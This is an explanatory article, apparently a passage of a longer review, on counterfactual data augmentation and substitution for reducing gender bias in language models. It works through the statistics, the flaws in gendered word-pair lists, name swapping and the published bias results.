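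When a model is trained on both the original and swapped text, the choice of which texts to copy affects how common gendered words are overall. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, also copied sentences without gendered words, so the whole collection doubled. Gupta and colleagues copied a text only if it contained a listed word. Both methods balance "he" and "she", since the other sentences contain neither, but copying selectively makes gendered text a larger share of the total.

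In WikiText-2, the Wikipedia collection that Lu and colleagues used, about 7,579 of 36,718 sentences (21%) contain a gendered word. Copying only those sentences would raise their share to 34%. The distortion is smaller when the units of text are longer. Gupta and colleagues used stretches of up to 1,024 tokens, about 78% of which contained something to swap.

### Swapping half the documents instead

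With CDA, every sentence in the training data has a near-duplicate. Hall Maudslay and colleagues proposed counterfactual data substitution (CDS) to avoid this. CDS swaps the gendered words in each document with a probability of 50% and otherwise leaves the document unchanged, so the collection stays the same length.

The counts now balance only on average. Take the same 80 "he" sentences and 20 "she" sentences about engineers, and let each be a document of its own. Whichever pronoun a document starts with, it ends up with "he" with probability one half. The number of "he" sentences therefore follows a binomial distribution with 100 trials, whose mean and standard deviation are

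$$100 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 50, \qquad \sqrt{100 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = 5$$

About 95% of the time, the result will lie between 40 and 60. The original imbalance does not affect this, so a collection with 99 "he" sentences and one "she" sentence would give the same distribution.

The remaining error is trivial for common words but can be large for rare ones. With 10,000 such documents, the standard deviation of each pronoun's count is 50, or half a percentage point. If an occupation appears in only four one-sentence documents, there is a one in eight chance that all four end up with the same pronoun, whereas CDA would give exactly four of each.

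Long documents also make the result less even, because all their sentences change together. If document *i* has *a<sub>i</sub>* sentences with "he" and "engineer" and *b<sub>i</sub>* with "she" and "engineer", it contributes *a<sub>i</sub>* or *b<sub>i</sub>* "he" sentences with equal probability, and the variance of the total *H* is

$$\text{Var}(H) = \tfrac{1}{4} \sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2$$

If the 100 sentences came from five documents of 20, each about a single person, the standard deviation would be about 22 instead of 5, so a few long biographies could leave an occupation quite unbalanced.

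One of several reasons Hall Maudslay and colleagues accepted this is that duplicated text has unnatural word frequencies. In ordinary text, many words occur only once. Under CDA, every unlisted word occurs an even number of times, so none occurs only once.

Duplication also violates Heaps' law, an empirical rule that the number of different words in a text grows roughly as a power of its length, with an exponent below one. With an exponent of 0.5, twice as much natural text would contain about 41% more different words, but a swapped copy adds almost none.

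This could matter in practice because embedding programs often ignore rare words. Hall Maudslay and colleagues discarded words with fewer than ten occurrences. With that cut-off, a word that occurs five times in the original text would be kept after CDA, because each of its five contexts would be counted twice.

A more straightforward reason to use CDS instead of CDA is that it leaves the length of the text unchanged. Word2Vec, the program used to learn the embeddings, takes time in proportion to that length, so CDA roughly doubles the training time. Swapping several attributes independently with CDA would double the text for each one, so three attributes would require eight versions.

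Counterfactual data swapping uses one coin toss per document to decide whether to swap its gendered words, which keeps the text coherent. In "Our engineer arrived. She was late. She apologised", a separate toss for each sentence would give the two pronouns different genders half the time.

The experiments tested only part of this reasoning. Hall Maudslay and colleagues reported that CDS was notably faster. They said that the effect of unnatural word frequencies was hard to predict and that they assumed it was better to avoid them. They didn't compare a coin toss per document with one per sentence, and they described the saving with several attributes only as a theoretical advantage.

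They compared the finished embeddings, with and without duplication, for the grammatical swap and for a version that also swaps first names. CDS did slightly better on most measures of direct bias, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison can't show which of the reasons was responsible, and it didn't include the naive swap.

Swapped sentences can still be unnatural even when duplicates are avoided. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* that changing only the gendered words produces word sequences that differ from those the model originally learned from, which harms its ability to model language. To fix this, they have a larger model rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. If they are right about the cause, CDS solves only part of the problem,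 since about half of its documents are still swapped word by word.

### Training on one side or both

Webster and colleagues call training on both the originals and the swapped copies two-sided, and training on the swapped copies alone one-sided. One-sided training makes sense only as an extra stage for a finished model. For example, a model that has already learned from 80 "he" sentences and 20 "she" sentences about engineers is then trained on 20 "he" sentences and 80 "she" sentences to offset the imbalance.

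The weakness of one-sided training is that the text doesn't show when the old and reversed associations cancel out. The old association survives if the model is trained too little, and the model learns the reverse if it is trained too much. Webster and colleagues found such reversals with BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words, and its smaller relative ALBERT. One-sided training shifted their measures of gender association more than two-sided training did, but it sometimes made the model link professions with the opposite gender from the one in the original data.

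However, that comparison changed both the text and the starting point. Webster and colleagues applied the one-sided text to public models that had already finished training, but used the two-sided text to train models from scratch, which took 36 hours for the large version of BERT. Some of the difference may come from the starting point. The two-sided method doesn't require training from scratch, since in a later experiment with first names they trained a public BERT model on two-sided text for an extra 100,000 steps. The two-sided method is the safer choice for anyone who can train on the longer text, because however long training continues, it moves the model towards equal counts and never past them.

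## Where one-to-one pairing fails

Swapping relies on the two words in a pair differing only in gender. "Brother" and "sister" come close, but many pairs on the published lists also differ in meaning or tone, and some gendered words have no counterpart at all. Most of the examples below use Lu and colleagues' 124 pairs and their naive swap. Srivastava and colleagues' 2024 list still included some of the same pairs, such as governor/matron and bachelor/spinster.

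The list still matters when a better program rewrites the sentences afterward. Parihar and colleagues use a larger model to rewrite sentences already swapped with a list, so the model starts with any mistakes introduced by the swap.

### Masculine words that now include women

With Lu and colleagues' list, "the manager said he was busy" becomes "the manageress said she was busy". The copy was supposed to show the model a woman in the same job, but it gives her a different job title. The sentence is still grammatical, so someone checking the output could easily miss the error.

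Suppose "actor" appears in 100 sentences of a collection, 80 with "he" and 20 with "she", and "actress" doesn't appear at all. If actor/actress is on the list, the swapped copy has 80 sentences with "she" and "actress", 20 with "he" and "actress", and none with "actor". After CDA, "actor" therefore still appears 80 times with "he" and 20 times with "she". If the pair isn't on the list, the copy has 80 sentences with "she" and "actor" and 20 with "he" and "actor", so after CDA "actor" appears 100 times with each pronoun.

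Real text also contains actresses, and they make the result worse. Let *n*(*g*, *w*) again be the number of original sentences containing both words. When both are on the list, the copy changes both, so

$$n_{\text{CDA}}(\text{he}, \text{actor}) = n(\text{he}, \text{actor}) + n(\text{she}, \text{actress})$$

$$n_{\text{CDA}}(\text{she}, \text{actor}) = n(\text{she}, \text{actor}) + n(\text{he}, \text{actress})$$

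Writers often mention actresses but almost never call a man an actress, so adding swapped copies of sentences increases only the number of times "actor" appears with "he". If the collection also has 60 sentences with "she" and "actress", "actor" ends up with "he" 140 times and with "she" 20 times. The ratio rises from 4:1 to 7:1, so the training text now links acting with men more strongly than it did before the swapped copies were added. CDS gives the same ratio on average, with half the counts.

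Hall Maudslay and colleagues wrote that pairs like manager/manageress and murderer/murderess may be counterproductive, because swapping them perpetuates a male reading of "manager", which has become gender-neutral. They still used Lu and colleagues' pairs in their experiments, so their results include this flaw.

Another problem with "manageress" is that hardly anyone uses it. *Gendered Job Descriptions*, a post on the Canadian legal site Slaw, notes that it would be rare nowadays to ask for the manageress of a shop. CDA makes both words of a pair equally common, so "manageress" appears in the training data as often as "manager".

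Gaps in the list sometimes prevent errors. The list includes "manager" but not "managers", so "she is one of the managers" correctly becomes "he is one of the managers", while "she is the manager" becomes "he is the manageress".

Lu and colleagues' bias score could not have revealed any of this, because none of the occupations they tested is on their pair list. They tested words such as "engineer", "nurse" and "flight attendant", but not "manager", "actor", "poet" or "priest", which are on the list.

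Some masculine words are also used when no particular person is meant. The AP Stylebook, which many American journalists follow, said in its 2011 edition to write "chairman" for a man or for the office in general, as quoted in *Gender-specific and gender-neutral language trends in the AP Stylebook* (James and Rawlins, 2024). A swap changes "the board will elect a chairman" to "the board will elect a chairwoman", so a sentence that allowed for a chair of any gender now specifies a woman.

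James and Rawlins also tracked such titles in online news from 2010 to 2021. "Business owner" overtook "businessman" in 2020, and "member of congress" narrowly overtook "congressman", but "chairman" remained far more common than "chairwoman" and "chairperson" combined. A similar shift happened earlier with "stewardess", which is also on Lu and colleagues' list. According to *Girls Uninterrupted*, a column on Vocabulary.com, its use in a historical collection of American English peaked in the 1970s, then declined as "flight attendant" rose. Neutral titles don't need to be paired on the list for a swap to balance them.

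The feminine word can also become the general one. *Who's a Masseuse?* (2016), a post on a sociology blog, suggests that this is happening to "masseuse", and that people might now call a man a masseuse. The post shows "masseuse" becoming more common and "masseur" less common, but notes that a change in subject matter could explain the trend. If the post is right, masseur/masseuse has the same problem as actor/actress, with "masseuse" as the word that swapping fails to balance.

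The fix for most of these words is to delete the pair. Deleting hunter/huntress, poet/poetess and millionaire/millionairess would do little harm, since it would produce only a few sentences like "he was a poetess". *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped only pronouns, in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions, and this still reduced gender bias in language models of two sizes. Swapping only pronouns is probably enough if the aim is to balance job titles. It works less well in text about families or royalty, where it produces sentences like "the king lost her crown".

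### When "actress" and "priestess" should stay on the list

People still say "actress", so deleting that pair has a real drawback. The usage note in the American Heritage Dictionary's *-ess* entry reports surveys of a panel of writers, scholars and other people who work with language. In 2016, 88% accepted a sentence that called Meryl Streep an actor, and 85% accepted a similar one with "actresses". The Slaw post reports that more than 75,000 women on LinkedIn described themselves as actresses.

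The panel's preference was clearer for groups of men and women, with 93% accepting "actors" and only 67% accepting "actors and actresses". "The actors took a bow" therefore usually describes a mixed cast, but a swap turns it into "the actresses took a bow", which refers only to women.

A compromise is a one-way entry that changes "actress" to "actor" but leaves "actor" alone. Draelos used one for "mayoress". The table shows how each option changes the collection described above, which has 80 male actors, 20 female actors and 60 actresses.

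| Treatment | "actor" with "he" | "actor" with "she" | "actress" with "he" | "actress" with "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 80 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| CDA, pair on the list | 140 | 20 | 20 | 140 |
| CDA, pair deleted | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| CDA, "actress" to "actor" only | 160 | 100 | 0 | 60 |

The one-way entry doesn't fully balance "actor". But it doesn't produce sentences that call a man an actress, and "he" and "she" each appear 160 times with either "actor" or "actress".

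Whether to pair "actor" with "actress" depends on the text. If "actor" almost never refers to a woman in a collection, the two words are true counterparts there, and the pair belongs on the list. The age of the text is only a rough guide, because "actor" applied to both sexes when women first appeared on the English stage, according to the Oxford English Dictionary as cited in the Slaw post. Reading a sample of sentences that contain both "actor" and "she" is safer.

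"Priestess" is harder still because it differs from "priest" in more than gender. Several Anglican churches ordain women as priests, while "priestess" mostly refers to women in ancient or pagan religions. If priest/priestess is on the list, "the bishop ordained her as a priest" becomes "the bishop ordained him as a priestess", which is the wrong word for a man and for an Anglican priest. If the pair is not on the list, "she was a priestess of Isis" becomes "he was a priestess of Isis".

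The Catholic Church ordains only men, so "the Catholic priest finished her sermon" describes something the Church's rules forbid. However, the word "priest" doesn't mean a man, and readers understand the sentence without difficulty. Whether a swap should preserve the Church's rule or treat it like any other imbalance between men and women in a job depends on the purpose of the training, which a dictionary of word pairs doesn't specify.

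A one-way entry from "priestess" to "priest" is probably the best choice for a mixed collection. "Priestess" is rare in most modern text, so the remaining imbalance is small. With 90 male priests, 10 female priests and 5 priestesses, "priest" ends up with "he" 105 times and "she" 100 times. No single entry is right for Anglican, Catholic and pagan texts alike, and a program that looks up words one at a time can't distinguish between them.

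### Pairs that differ in standing

In pairs like author/authoress, one word is the neutral, dominant term and the other is what linguists call "marked", or specialised, as the linguist Anne Curzan explains in Michigan Public's *Marked nouns a hit at gender equality* (2013). According to the American Heritage Dictionary, a feminine ending can suggest that the work is somehow different when a woman does it. A swap treats the two words as equals, so it loses this difference or moves it to the wrong person.

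Some of Lu and colleagues' pairs differ in meaning as well as gender. Swapping turns "the governor vetoed the bill" into "the matron vetoed the bill", but a matron may run a hospital ward or look after children at a boarding school, not veto bills. "Governor" also has the same counting problem as "actor", since women can be governors. "She is the governor" becomes "he is the matron", which leaves "governor" as strongly associated with men as before.

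The pair tutors/governesses changes "the university hired two tutors" to "the university hired two governesses", although governesses traditionally taught children in private houses. The swap correctly leaves the singular "tutor" unchanged only because the list omits it, so adding tutor/governess would make the result worse.

Swapping "masters" and "mistresses" changes the meaning in both directions. "Three chess masters" becomes "three chess mistresses", which suggests lovers rather than expert players, and "the king's mistresses" becomes "the queen's masters", which suggests people with authority over her rather than her lovers. "Bachelor" and "spinster" are closer in literal meaning, since both refer to unmarried people, but "an eligible bachelor" is a compliment and "an eligible spinster" sounds like a joke.

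After CDA, "eligible" appears as often with "spinster" as with "bachelor", which misrepresents how people use both words. A language model needs to represent what people mean by "spinster", including the insult. Giving "spinster" the contexts of "bachelor" might offset any unkind associations that "bachelor" lacks, which is the kind of change CDA is meant to make. But a sentence such as "she is single and much in demand" can associate women with being eligible without changing what any word means.

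A list maker can remove governor/matron, tutors/governesses and masters/mistresses, but English has no good one-word counterpart for "bachelor". The 222-pair list includes "bachelorette", which mostly suggests parties and television shows. "Single woman" is a phrase, so a program that replaces one word with another can't handle it. Even a more careful list maker could only choose the least bad option.

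### Words with several senses

Many gendered words also have meanings that have nothing to do with gender. The best-known example comes from Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, who applied Hall Maudslay and colleagues' method to a collection of online biographies. "Memory received her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" became "Memory received his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". (Memory is the person's first name, which the program left alone.)

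Lu and colleagues' list has plenty of other words like this.

| Original | After the naive swap |
|---|---|
| The dam burst. | The sire burst. |
| The museum owns six mummies. | The museum owns six daddies. |
| They had a host of problems. | They had a hostess of problems. |
| The farmer sows wheat. | The farmer boars wheat. |
| He grooms horses. | She brides horses. |

(A sire and a dam are the father and mother of an animal, a sense that is much rarer than the dam across a river.)

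A single sentence of this kind does little harm, but the effect on a rare word can be large. Suppose that in a collection of biographies "bachelor" refers to a degree 950 times and to an unmarried man 50 times, and "spinster" appears 20 times. After CDA, each word appears 1,020 times, and about 93% of the uses of "spinster" refer to a university degree. A word embedding trained on this text would place "spinster" among academic qualifications.

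Tokpo and Calders also used a small version of GPT-2 to measure how natural the swapped text was. The model's perplexity was 56.6 on the original biographies and 59.8 on those swapped using Hall Maudslay and colleagues' words and names. On a collection of online comments, it rose from 100.8 to 109.5. These modest increases suggest that most swapped sentences were reasonably natural. Perplexity doesn't distinguish badly paired words from other faults, such as missing words, so the pairs may account for only part of the rise.

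Using part-of-speech tags to swap only nouns prevents the last two errors in the table, where "sows" and "grooms" are verbs. The tags don't help with "dam", "mummies" or "Bachelor", which are nouns in both senses. Exceptions for fixed phrases such as "Bachelor of" and "a host of" would prevent many of these errors. Deleting pairs whose gendered sense is rare, such as sire/dam (the parents of a racehorse), would also be sensible, because swapping them does nothing to reduce stereotypes of nurses and engineers.

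Some uses will still be missed. "The host was down" could mean that a computer failed or that the person giving the party was sad, and a reader needs the surrounding sentences to know which. In their news study, James and Rawlins left out "chair" as an alternative to "chairman" because they similarly couldn't separate the title from the furniture.

### Missing words and mismatched partners

Other errors are oversights in the word list. Tokpo and Calders give the example "Laura discovered her passion for programming after teaching herself some Python". The program changed "Laura" to "Anthony" and "her" to "his" but left "herself" unchanged because himself/herself was not on the list. It produced "Anthony discovered his passion for programming after teaching herself some Python".

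In coreference resolution, this mismatch is worse than bad grammar because the human labels carry over from the original text and now mark "Anthony" and "herself" as the same person. A system trained on enough of these examples could learn to ignore gender where it is a useful clue. Adding the pair "himself"/"herself" fixes the problem, since each word has only one use and one partner.

Lu and colleagues' list also handles "ladies and gentlemen" badly. It pairs "lady" with "gentleman", but it pairs "ladies" with "lords" and omits "gentlemen", so the phrase becomes "lords and gentlemen", which refers only to men. A mechanical check can find this sort of mistake by testing whether every singular noun on the list has its plural and whether the plurals are paired the same way as the singulars.

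Differences between British and American spelling also cause errors. The list pairs "dad" with "mom" and "daddy" with "mummy" but omits "mum" and "mommy", so "My mum and dad got married" becomes "My mum and mom got married". Because "mum" is never swapped, the most common informal word for a mother in British text keeps its old associations.

"Mum" and "mom" can both be swapped for "dad", but "dad" can be swapped for only one of them. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how closely gender bias and factual knowledge of gender are entangled in language models, avoids this problem by listing male and female words in separate columns without matching them one to one. The female column has "mum", "mom", "mummy", "mommy" and "mother", while the male column has only "dad", "daddy" and "father". "Friar" and "monk" are both listed opposite "nun". Because the original and swapped prompts must be the same length,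 the study sometimes picks a gendered word with the right number of tokens instead of the one closest in meaning. This is reasonable for a test of how models process gender, but the choice of counterpart can then have little to do with meaning.

In training text, a program could use "mum" in documents with British spelling and "mom" in all others. This requires a simple rule in addition to the word list.

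Titles don't pair one to one because "Mrs" and "Miss" indicate marital status and "Mr" does not. Lu and colleagues pair "Mr" with "Mrs" and omit "Miss" and "Ms", and Zhao and colleagues' crowdsourced rules also change "Mr." to "Mrs." With Lu and colleagues' list, "Ms. Patel thanked Mr. Jones" becomes "Ms. Patel thanked Mrs. Jones", so both people are now women. "Mr. Jones is a bachelor" becomes "Mrs. Jones is a spinster", which is contradictory if "Mrs." means that Jones is married.

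It would be better to turn all three female titles into "Mr" and to turn "Mr" into "Ms", which also avoids implying a marital status. But then "Ms" becomes far more common, and "Mrs" less common relative to the other titles. In a Victorian novel, "Ms" would also be an anachronism. A program could instead choose among the three titles at random, in proportion to how often each appears in the text. Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggest exploring something similar for first names when one gender has more names than the other. Choosing titles this way would keep their overall frequencies realistic, but it can still give a woman the title "Miss" in a sentence about her husband.

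Better lists can fix most of these faults, and the work is more tedious than difficult. But no list stays complete, because new words and spellings keep appearing.

### Bodies and facts

Some sentences have no sensible swapped version, whatever words are on the list. Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, warn that blind swapping turns "she gave birth" into "he gave birth". Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI*, give the example of a woman with menopausal hot flashes becoming a man with menopausal hot flashes. Hall Maudslay and colleagues note that words like "breastfeed" and "uterus" are hard to pair.

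CDA systematically produces sentences such as "he gave birth". It makes every word that is not on its list of gendered pairs appear equally often with both words of a pair, and "birth" is not on the list. If a collection contains "she gave birth" 1,000 times and "he gave birth" never, the augmented collection contains each of them 1,000 times. CDA therefore removes the link between women and childbirth as completely as it removes the link between men and engineering.

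Swapping "she" for "he" in sentences about childbirth may help a coreference system, since some transgender men give birth and the system should link "he" to the right person when a text describes one. The same swap could harm a model that answers medical questions, because it has to identify which patients might be pregnant.

The usual fix is a second list, of words that block a swap. Before swapping patients' genders, *Sense and Sensitivity* searched each case for terms in six categories, including pregnancy, anatomy, hormones and certain cancers. It left out any case with a match, so 41 of its 100 cancer cases and 29 of its 195 posts from a medical forum had no swapped version.

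This list is also too broad. It includes "period", which would match "over a period of two weeks" as well as menstruation, and "ultrasound" and "thyroid", although doctors examine men's thyroids too. In a test, these false matches only reduce the number of cases.

Filters that exclude passages from swapping do more harm in training text, because a passage without a swapped copy keeps its old associations. Suppose that "nurse" appears with "she" 90 times and with "he" 10 times, and that 60 of the 90 passages mention pregnancy. If the program leaves those 60 out of the copy, "nurse" then appears with "she" 100 times and with "he" only 40 times. Filtering to protect facts about pregnancy therefore also preserves stereotypes about the people who work with pregnant women.

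Historical facts are even harder to protect. *Counter-GAP* (2023), a test set for coreference resolution, treats a swapped example as invalid if it contradicts common knowledge, such as the gender of a historical person, or if the swap changes who a pronoun refers to or makes that unclear. Names can help a program identify some historical people, but many facts about men and women involve no names. Swapping turns "In 1920 American women won the right to vote" into "In 1920 American men won the right to vote". No word in the sentence reliably marks it as an exception, since "vote" and "right" also appear in many sentences that a program can safely swap. Recognising the error requires historical knowledge that a word list doesn't contain.

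### People who are neither men nor women

If a text says that Alex is an engineer and uses "they" for Alex, swapping words with a two-column list produces an identical copy. Suppose a collection mentions engineers 100 times, 80 times with "he", 18 times with "she" and twice with singular "they". After CDA adds the swapped copies, the totals are 98, 98 and 4. "He" and "she" are now equally common, but the share of "they" is still 2%. Hall Maudslay and colleagues acknowledge that the strict use of pairings imposes a gender binary and that work on reducing bias almost entirely ignores non-binary identities.

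*Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* shows that swapping male and female words does not also help a model handle singular "they". The paper, by three researchers at Grammarly, tested three programs that correct grammar. Exchanging male and female words changed the programs' scores by less than one point out of 100, while replacing "he" and "she" with singular "they" lowered them by 6 to 10 points. Some of the "corrections" were grammatically wrong and also misdescribed people. For example, a program might change "they are a linguist" to "they are linguists", as though "they" could only be plural.

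The researchers then trained one of the programs further. After training on ordinary data alone, it scored 5.9 points lower on sentences with singular "they" than on the originals. Adding 50,000 sentences with male and female words swapped left the gap at 5.4 points, while adding 50,000 sentences with singular "they" cut it to 1.4. A linguist looked for corrections that changed someone's pronoun or made one person plural. Out of 195 test sentences, the linguist found 32 such errors after training on ordinary data, 34 with the male and female swaps added, and 8 with the "they" sentences added.

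Adding a third column with "they" next to "he" and "she" would not solve the problem, because "they" is usually plural, and a program that turned every "they" into "she" would change references to groups into references to individual women. The Grammarly researchers therefore swapped in only one direction, from "he" or "she" to "they", and only where a coreference system found a singular noun or name for the same person. They thought the programs did badly because singular "they" is much rarer than plural "they", so it was important to add examples that could only be singular.

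Adding a third column of neutral words works for some nouns. "Parent", "sibling" and "spouse" cover both genders, but English has no everyday word for both "aunt" and "uncle". People who go by "they" may also still use gendered nouns for themselves. For this reason, the Grammarly researchers left words like "fireman" unchanged, so their text included firemen who go by "they". The researchers did not cover newer pronouns such as "ze" and "xe", which are so rare that a swap would have to create nearly all the examples.

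Measuring bias in embeddings is easier to extend beyond word pairs than swapping text is, because it doesn't require grammatical sentences. Sun and colleagues describe a 2019 method that replaces the pairs used to find a gender direction with sets of three or more words, so that it can also detect bias involving non-binary people. Adding pronouns to the list used for swapping text gives the program more options, but no information about which one a particular person uses.

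## First names and proper nouns

Lists of gendered word pairs usually leave out first names, so a swap can turn "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth". Leaving "Queen Elizabeth" unchanged avoids the mismatch but preserves any stereotype in the text about her. News and encyclopedia articles are largely about named people, so this choice affects much of the training text. Some researchers skip gendered words that refer to a named person, some replace the names with codes, and others swap the names too.

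### Skipping named people

The grammatical swap by Lu and colleagues skips words that refer to a named person. Human labels identified these words in their coreference data, but most text has no such labels, so a program has to run a coreference system first. Those systems have gender biases of their own. If the system fails to connect "she" with an engineer called Elizabeth, the program will change "she" to "he" and leave the name unchanged.

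Hall Maudslay and colleagues illustrated a more basic objection with "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive". Because "he" refers to Tom, CDA leaves it unchanged in the copy, so the model trains on the same sentence twice. They argued that this strengthens the link between "he" and "executive".

This is true of the raw count but not necessarily of the proportion. Suppose that "executive" appears in 80 sentences with "he" and 20 with "she", and that 60 of the men and 10 of the women are named. The copy leaves those 70 sentences unchanged and swaps the gender in the other 30, so it has 70 sentences with "he" and 30 with "she". Together, the original and the copy have 150 with "he" and 50 with "she". The gap has grown from 60 sentences to 100, but the share with "he" has fallen from 80% to 75%.

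In general, let *N* be the number of original sentences, *h* the number about named men and *u* the number about unnamed people. After CDA, the share with "he" is

$$\frac{2h + u}{2N}$$

This is higher than the original share only if most of the unnamed people are women. For example, with 60 named men, 10 named women, 10 unnamed men and 20 unnamed women, men's share rises from 70% to 75%. So skipping usually corrects too little of the skew rather than making it worse. CDS leaves the stereotypes in sentences about named people, but it doesn't duplicate those sentences in the training data.

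### Replacing names with codes

Zhao and colleagues used codes like "E1" in their training text as well as in the phrases they showed to crowdworkers. An automatic name finder replaces each name with its own code throughout a document, so a coreference system can still track each person. "John went to his house" can then become "E1 went to her house" without a mismatch between name and pronoun. The swapped text also avoids false claims about real people because it no longer names them.

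The codes alone lowered the OntoNotes score of the researchers' neural coreference system from 67.7 to 66.4 out of 100. Adding the swapped text lowered it by another 0.2.

Codes alone didn't reliably reduce bias either. The researchers used WinoBias, a set of test sentences that identify people only by occupation, and compared scores on sentences that fit gender stereotypes with scores on sentences that contradict them. Codes narrowed the gap from 26.6 to 21.3 points on the harder type of sentence but widened it from 13.5 to 16.1 on the easier type.

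Replacing names with codes is reasonable for coreference resolution, where the system only has to group words that refer to the same entity. It would be a poor choice for a general language model, which has to write about people such as Barack Obama by name and get facts about them right.

### Swapping the names too

The names intervention pairs every common first name with a fixed name of the other gender. For example, "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive" might become "Susan ... She is a successful and powerful executive". The program swaps both the name and the pronoun, so it doesn't need to work out whether they refer to the same person.

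Hall Maudslay and colleagues took their names from US Social Security records, which count first names by gender for people born after 1879. They wanted the names in each pair to match in frequency and in how strongly they indicate gender.

If a common name is paired with a rare one, the common name's contexts can dominate the data for both. Suppose "James" appears in 1,000 sentences and "Sybil" in 10. If they are partners, CDA leaves each name in 1,010 sentences, 99% of which came from text about a James. "Sybil" would then, like "James", appear mostly in contexts where men used to appear.

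The gender-specificity of names matters because both men and women are called Taylor. If "Taylor" is paired with "John", swapping a text about a man called Taylor changes his name to "John", which is still a man's name, but changes "he" to "she".

The matching has four steps:

1. Take the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender, assigning a name to the gender that uses it more.
2. Give each name two coordinates: its count for that main gender and its count for the other.
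3. Calculate the distance between every male name and every female name.
4. Choose the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance.

Here is a small example with invented counts, in thousands. The coordinates are in brackets, and the other numbers are distances.

| | Mary (45, 0) | Sybil (5, 0) | Taylor (17, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| James (50, 0) | 5 | 45 | 35.1 |
| Carl (20, 0) | 25 | 15 | 12.4 |
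| Jordan (20, 12) | 27.7 | 19.2 | 3 |

The distance between Carl and Taylor, for instance, is

$$\sqrt{(20-17)^2 + (0-12)^2} \approx 12.4$$

Pairing James with Mary, Carl with Sybil, and Jordan with Taylor gives 5 + 15 + 3 = 23, the lowest total of the six possible pairings. Taylor is Carl's closest match, but pairing them would leave Sybil for Jordan and raise the total to 5 + 12.4 + 19.2 = 36.6. Frequency alone couldn't have determined these pairings, because Carl and Jordan are equally common as men's names.

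With 2,500 names of each gender, the number of possible pairings has more than 7,400 digits. The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm from 1955, finds the best pairing without trying them all.

The program must also recognise when a word is a name, since "Rose", "Amber" and "Mark" are ordinary words too. Hall Maudslay and colleagues used named entity recognition, which labels the names in a text. According to the notes to the released code, *Counterfactual Data Substitution* by rowanhm, the default recogniser sometimes wrongly labels "rob" and "rose" as people. The release also has only 1,000 name pairs, so anyone who uses it unchanged will miss names that the experiment covered.

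### Why direct bias is not enough

To judge whether swapping names helps, Hall Maudslay and colleagues needed a test of indirect bias. They adapted one from Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, which had shown that projection debiasing mostly hides bias. (Hila Gonen worked on both papers.)

After projection debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but most neutral words stay about as close to each other as they were. "Nurse" still has "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" as neighbours, so anyone who knows the stereotypes can infer which gender it was associated with.

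Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then sorted the words' debiased vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing and 50% for a random split.

They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict each word's original bias from its debiased vector, then tested it on 4,000 others. It was right for 88.9% of them, down from 98.3% before debiasing. The gender-neutral embedding that came with the 222-pair list did even worse at hiding this bias, as the classifier was right for 96.5% of its words.

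Gonen and Goldberg considered this the more serious kind of bias. A program that screens job applications can learn to score words typical of men's CVs higher, and then similar words too, even if the applications never contain "he" or "she".

### What swapping names achieved

Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained word embeddings on two large collections, Wikipedia and the news text in English Gigaword. They compared eight treatments with untreated text. Five swapped words in the text, and three used projection debiasing to remove one or two gender directions. One of those three also treated the 5,000 matched names as gendered pairs.

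They measured direct bias with three WEAT tests. Two checked whether maths and science words were closer to male words than arts words were. The third checked whether career words were closer to male names such as "John", and family words to female names such as "Amy". The table gives the effect sizes. Zero means no bias, a negative number means a reversed stereotype, and the maximum is 2 because the word sets are equal in size.

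| Treatment | Gigaword: maths | Gigaword: science | Gigaword: careers | Wikipedia: maths | Wikipedia: science | Wikipedia: careers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.74 | 1.64 | 1.51 | 1.88 |
| CDA, naive swap | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.79 | 1.58 | 1.66 | 1.87 |
| CDA, grammatical swap | 1.16 | 1.46 | 1.77 | 1.52 | 1.57 | 1.84 |
| CDA, names swapped | −0.49 | 0.34 | 1.45 | 1.06 | 1.54 | 1.65 |
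| CDS, grammatical swap | 0.96 | 1.31 | 1.78 | 1.45 | 1.53 | 1.87 |
| CDS, names swapped | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.45 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 1.65 |
| Projection, one direction | −0.73 | 0.31 | 1.24 | 1.28 | 1.36 | 1.81 |
| Projection, two directions | −0.73 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.67 |
| Projection, two directions, with names | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.59 | −0.46 | −0.42 | 0.85 |

On Wikipedia, the grammatical swap, which skips named people, barely changed any of the scores. There is also little sign that it strengthened stereotypes, since its scores rose only slightly in a couple of tests, as did the naive swap's.

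Swapping names clearly helped, but the link between names and careers remained statistically significant in both collections. This is surprising, because the test names are so common that they were almost certainly among the 5,000 names. Part of the explanation may be that the effect size divides the gap between two groups by the spread of individual scores, so a small but consistent gap can still produce a large effect size. The name recogniser may also have missed some names.

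Projection debiasing did slightly better overall on direct bias, and much better on Wikipedia once it included names. If direct bias were the only measure, there would be little reason to swap text.

The results for indirect bias were very different. Hall Maudslay and colleagues clustered the 1,000 most biased words and scored how well the clusters matched gender, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. CDS with names swapped reduced this score, called cluster purity, by 58% to 0.420 on Gigaword and by 39% to 0.609 on Wikipedia. Projection debiasing with the same names reduced it by only 11% and 1%, so the benefit doesn't come just from a longer list.

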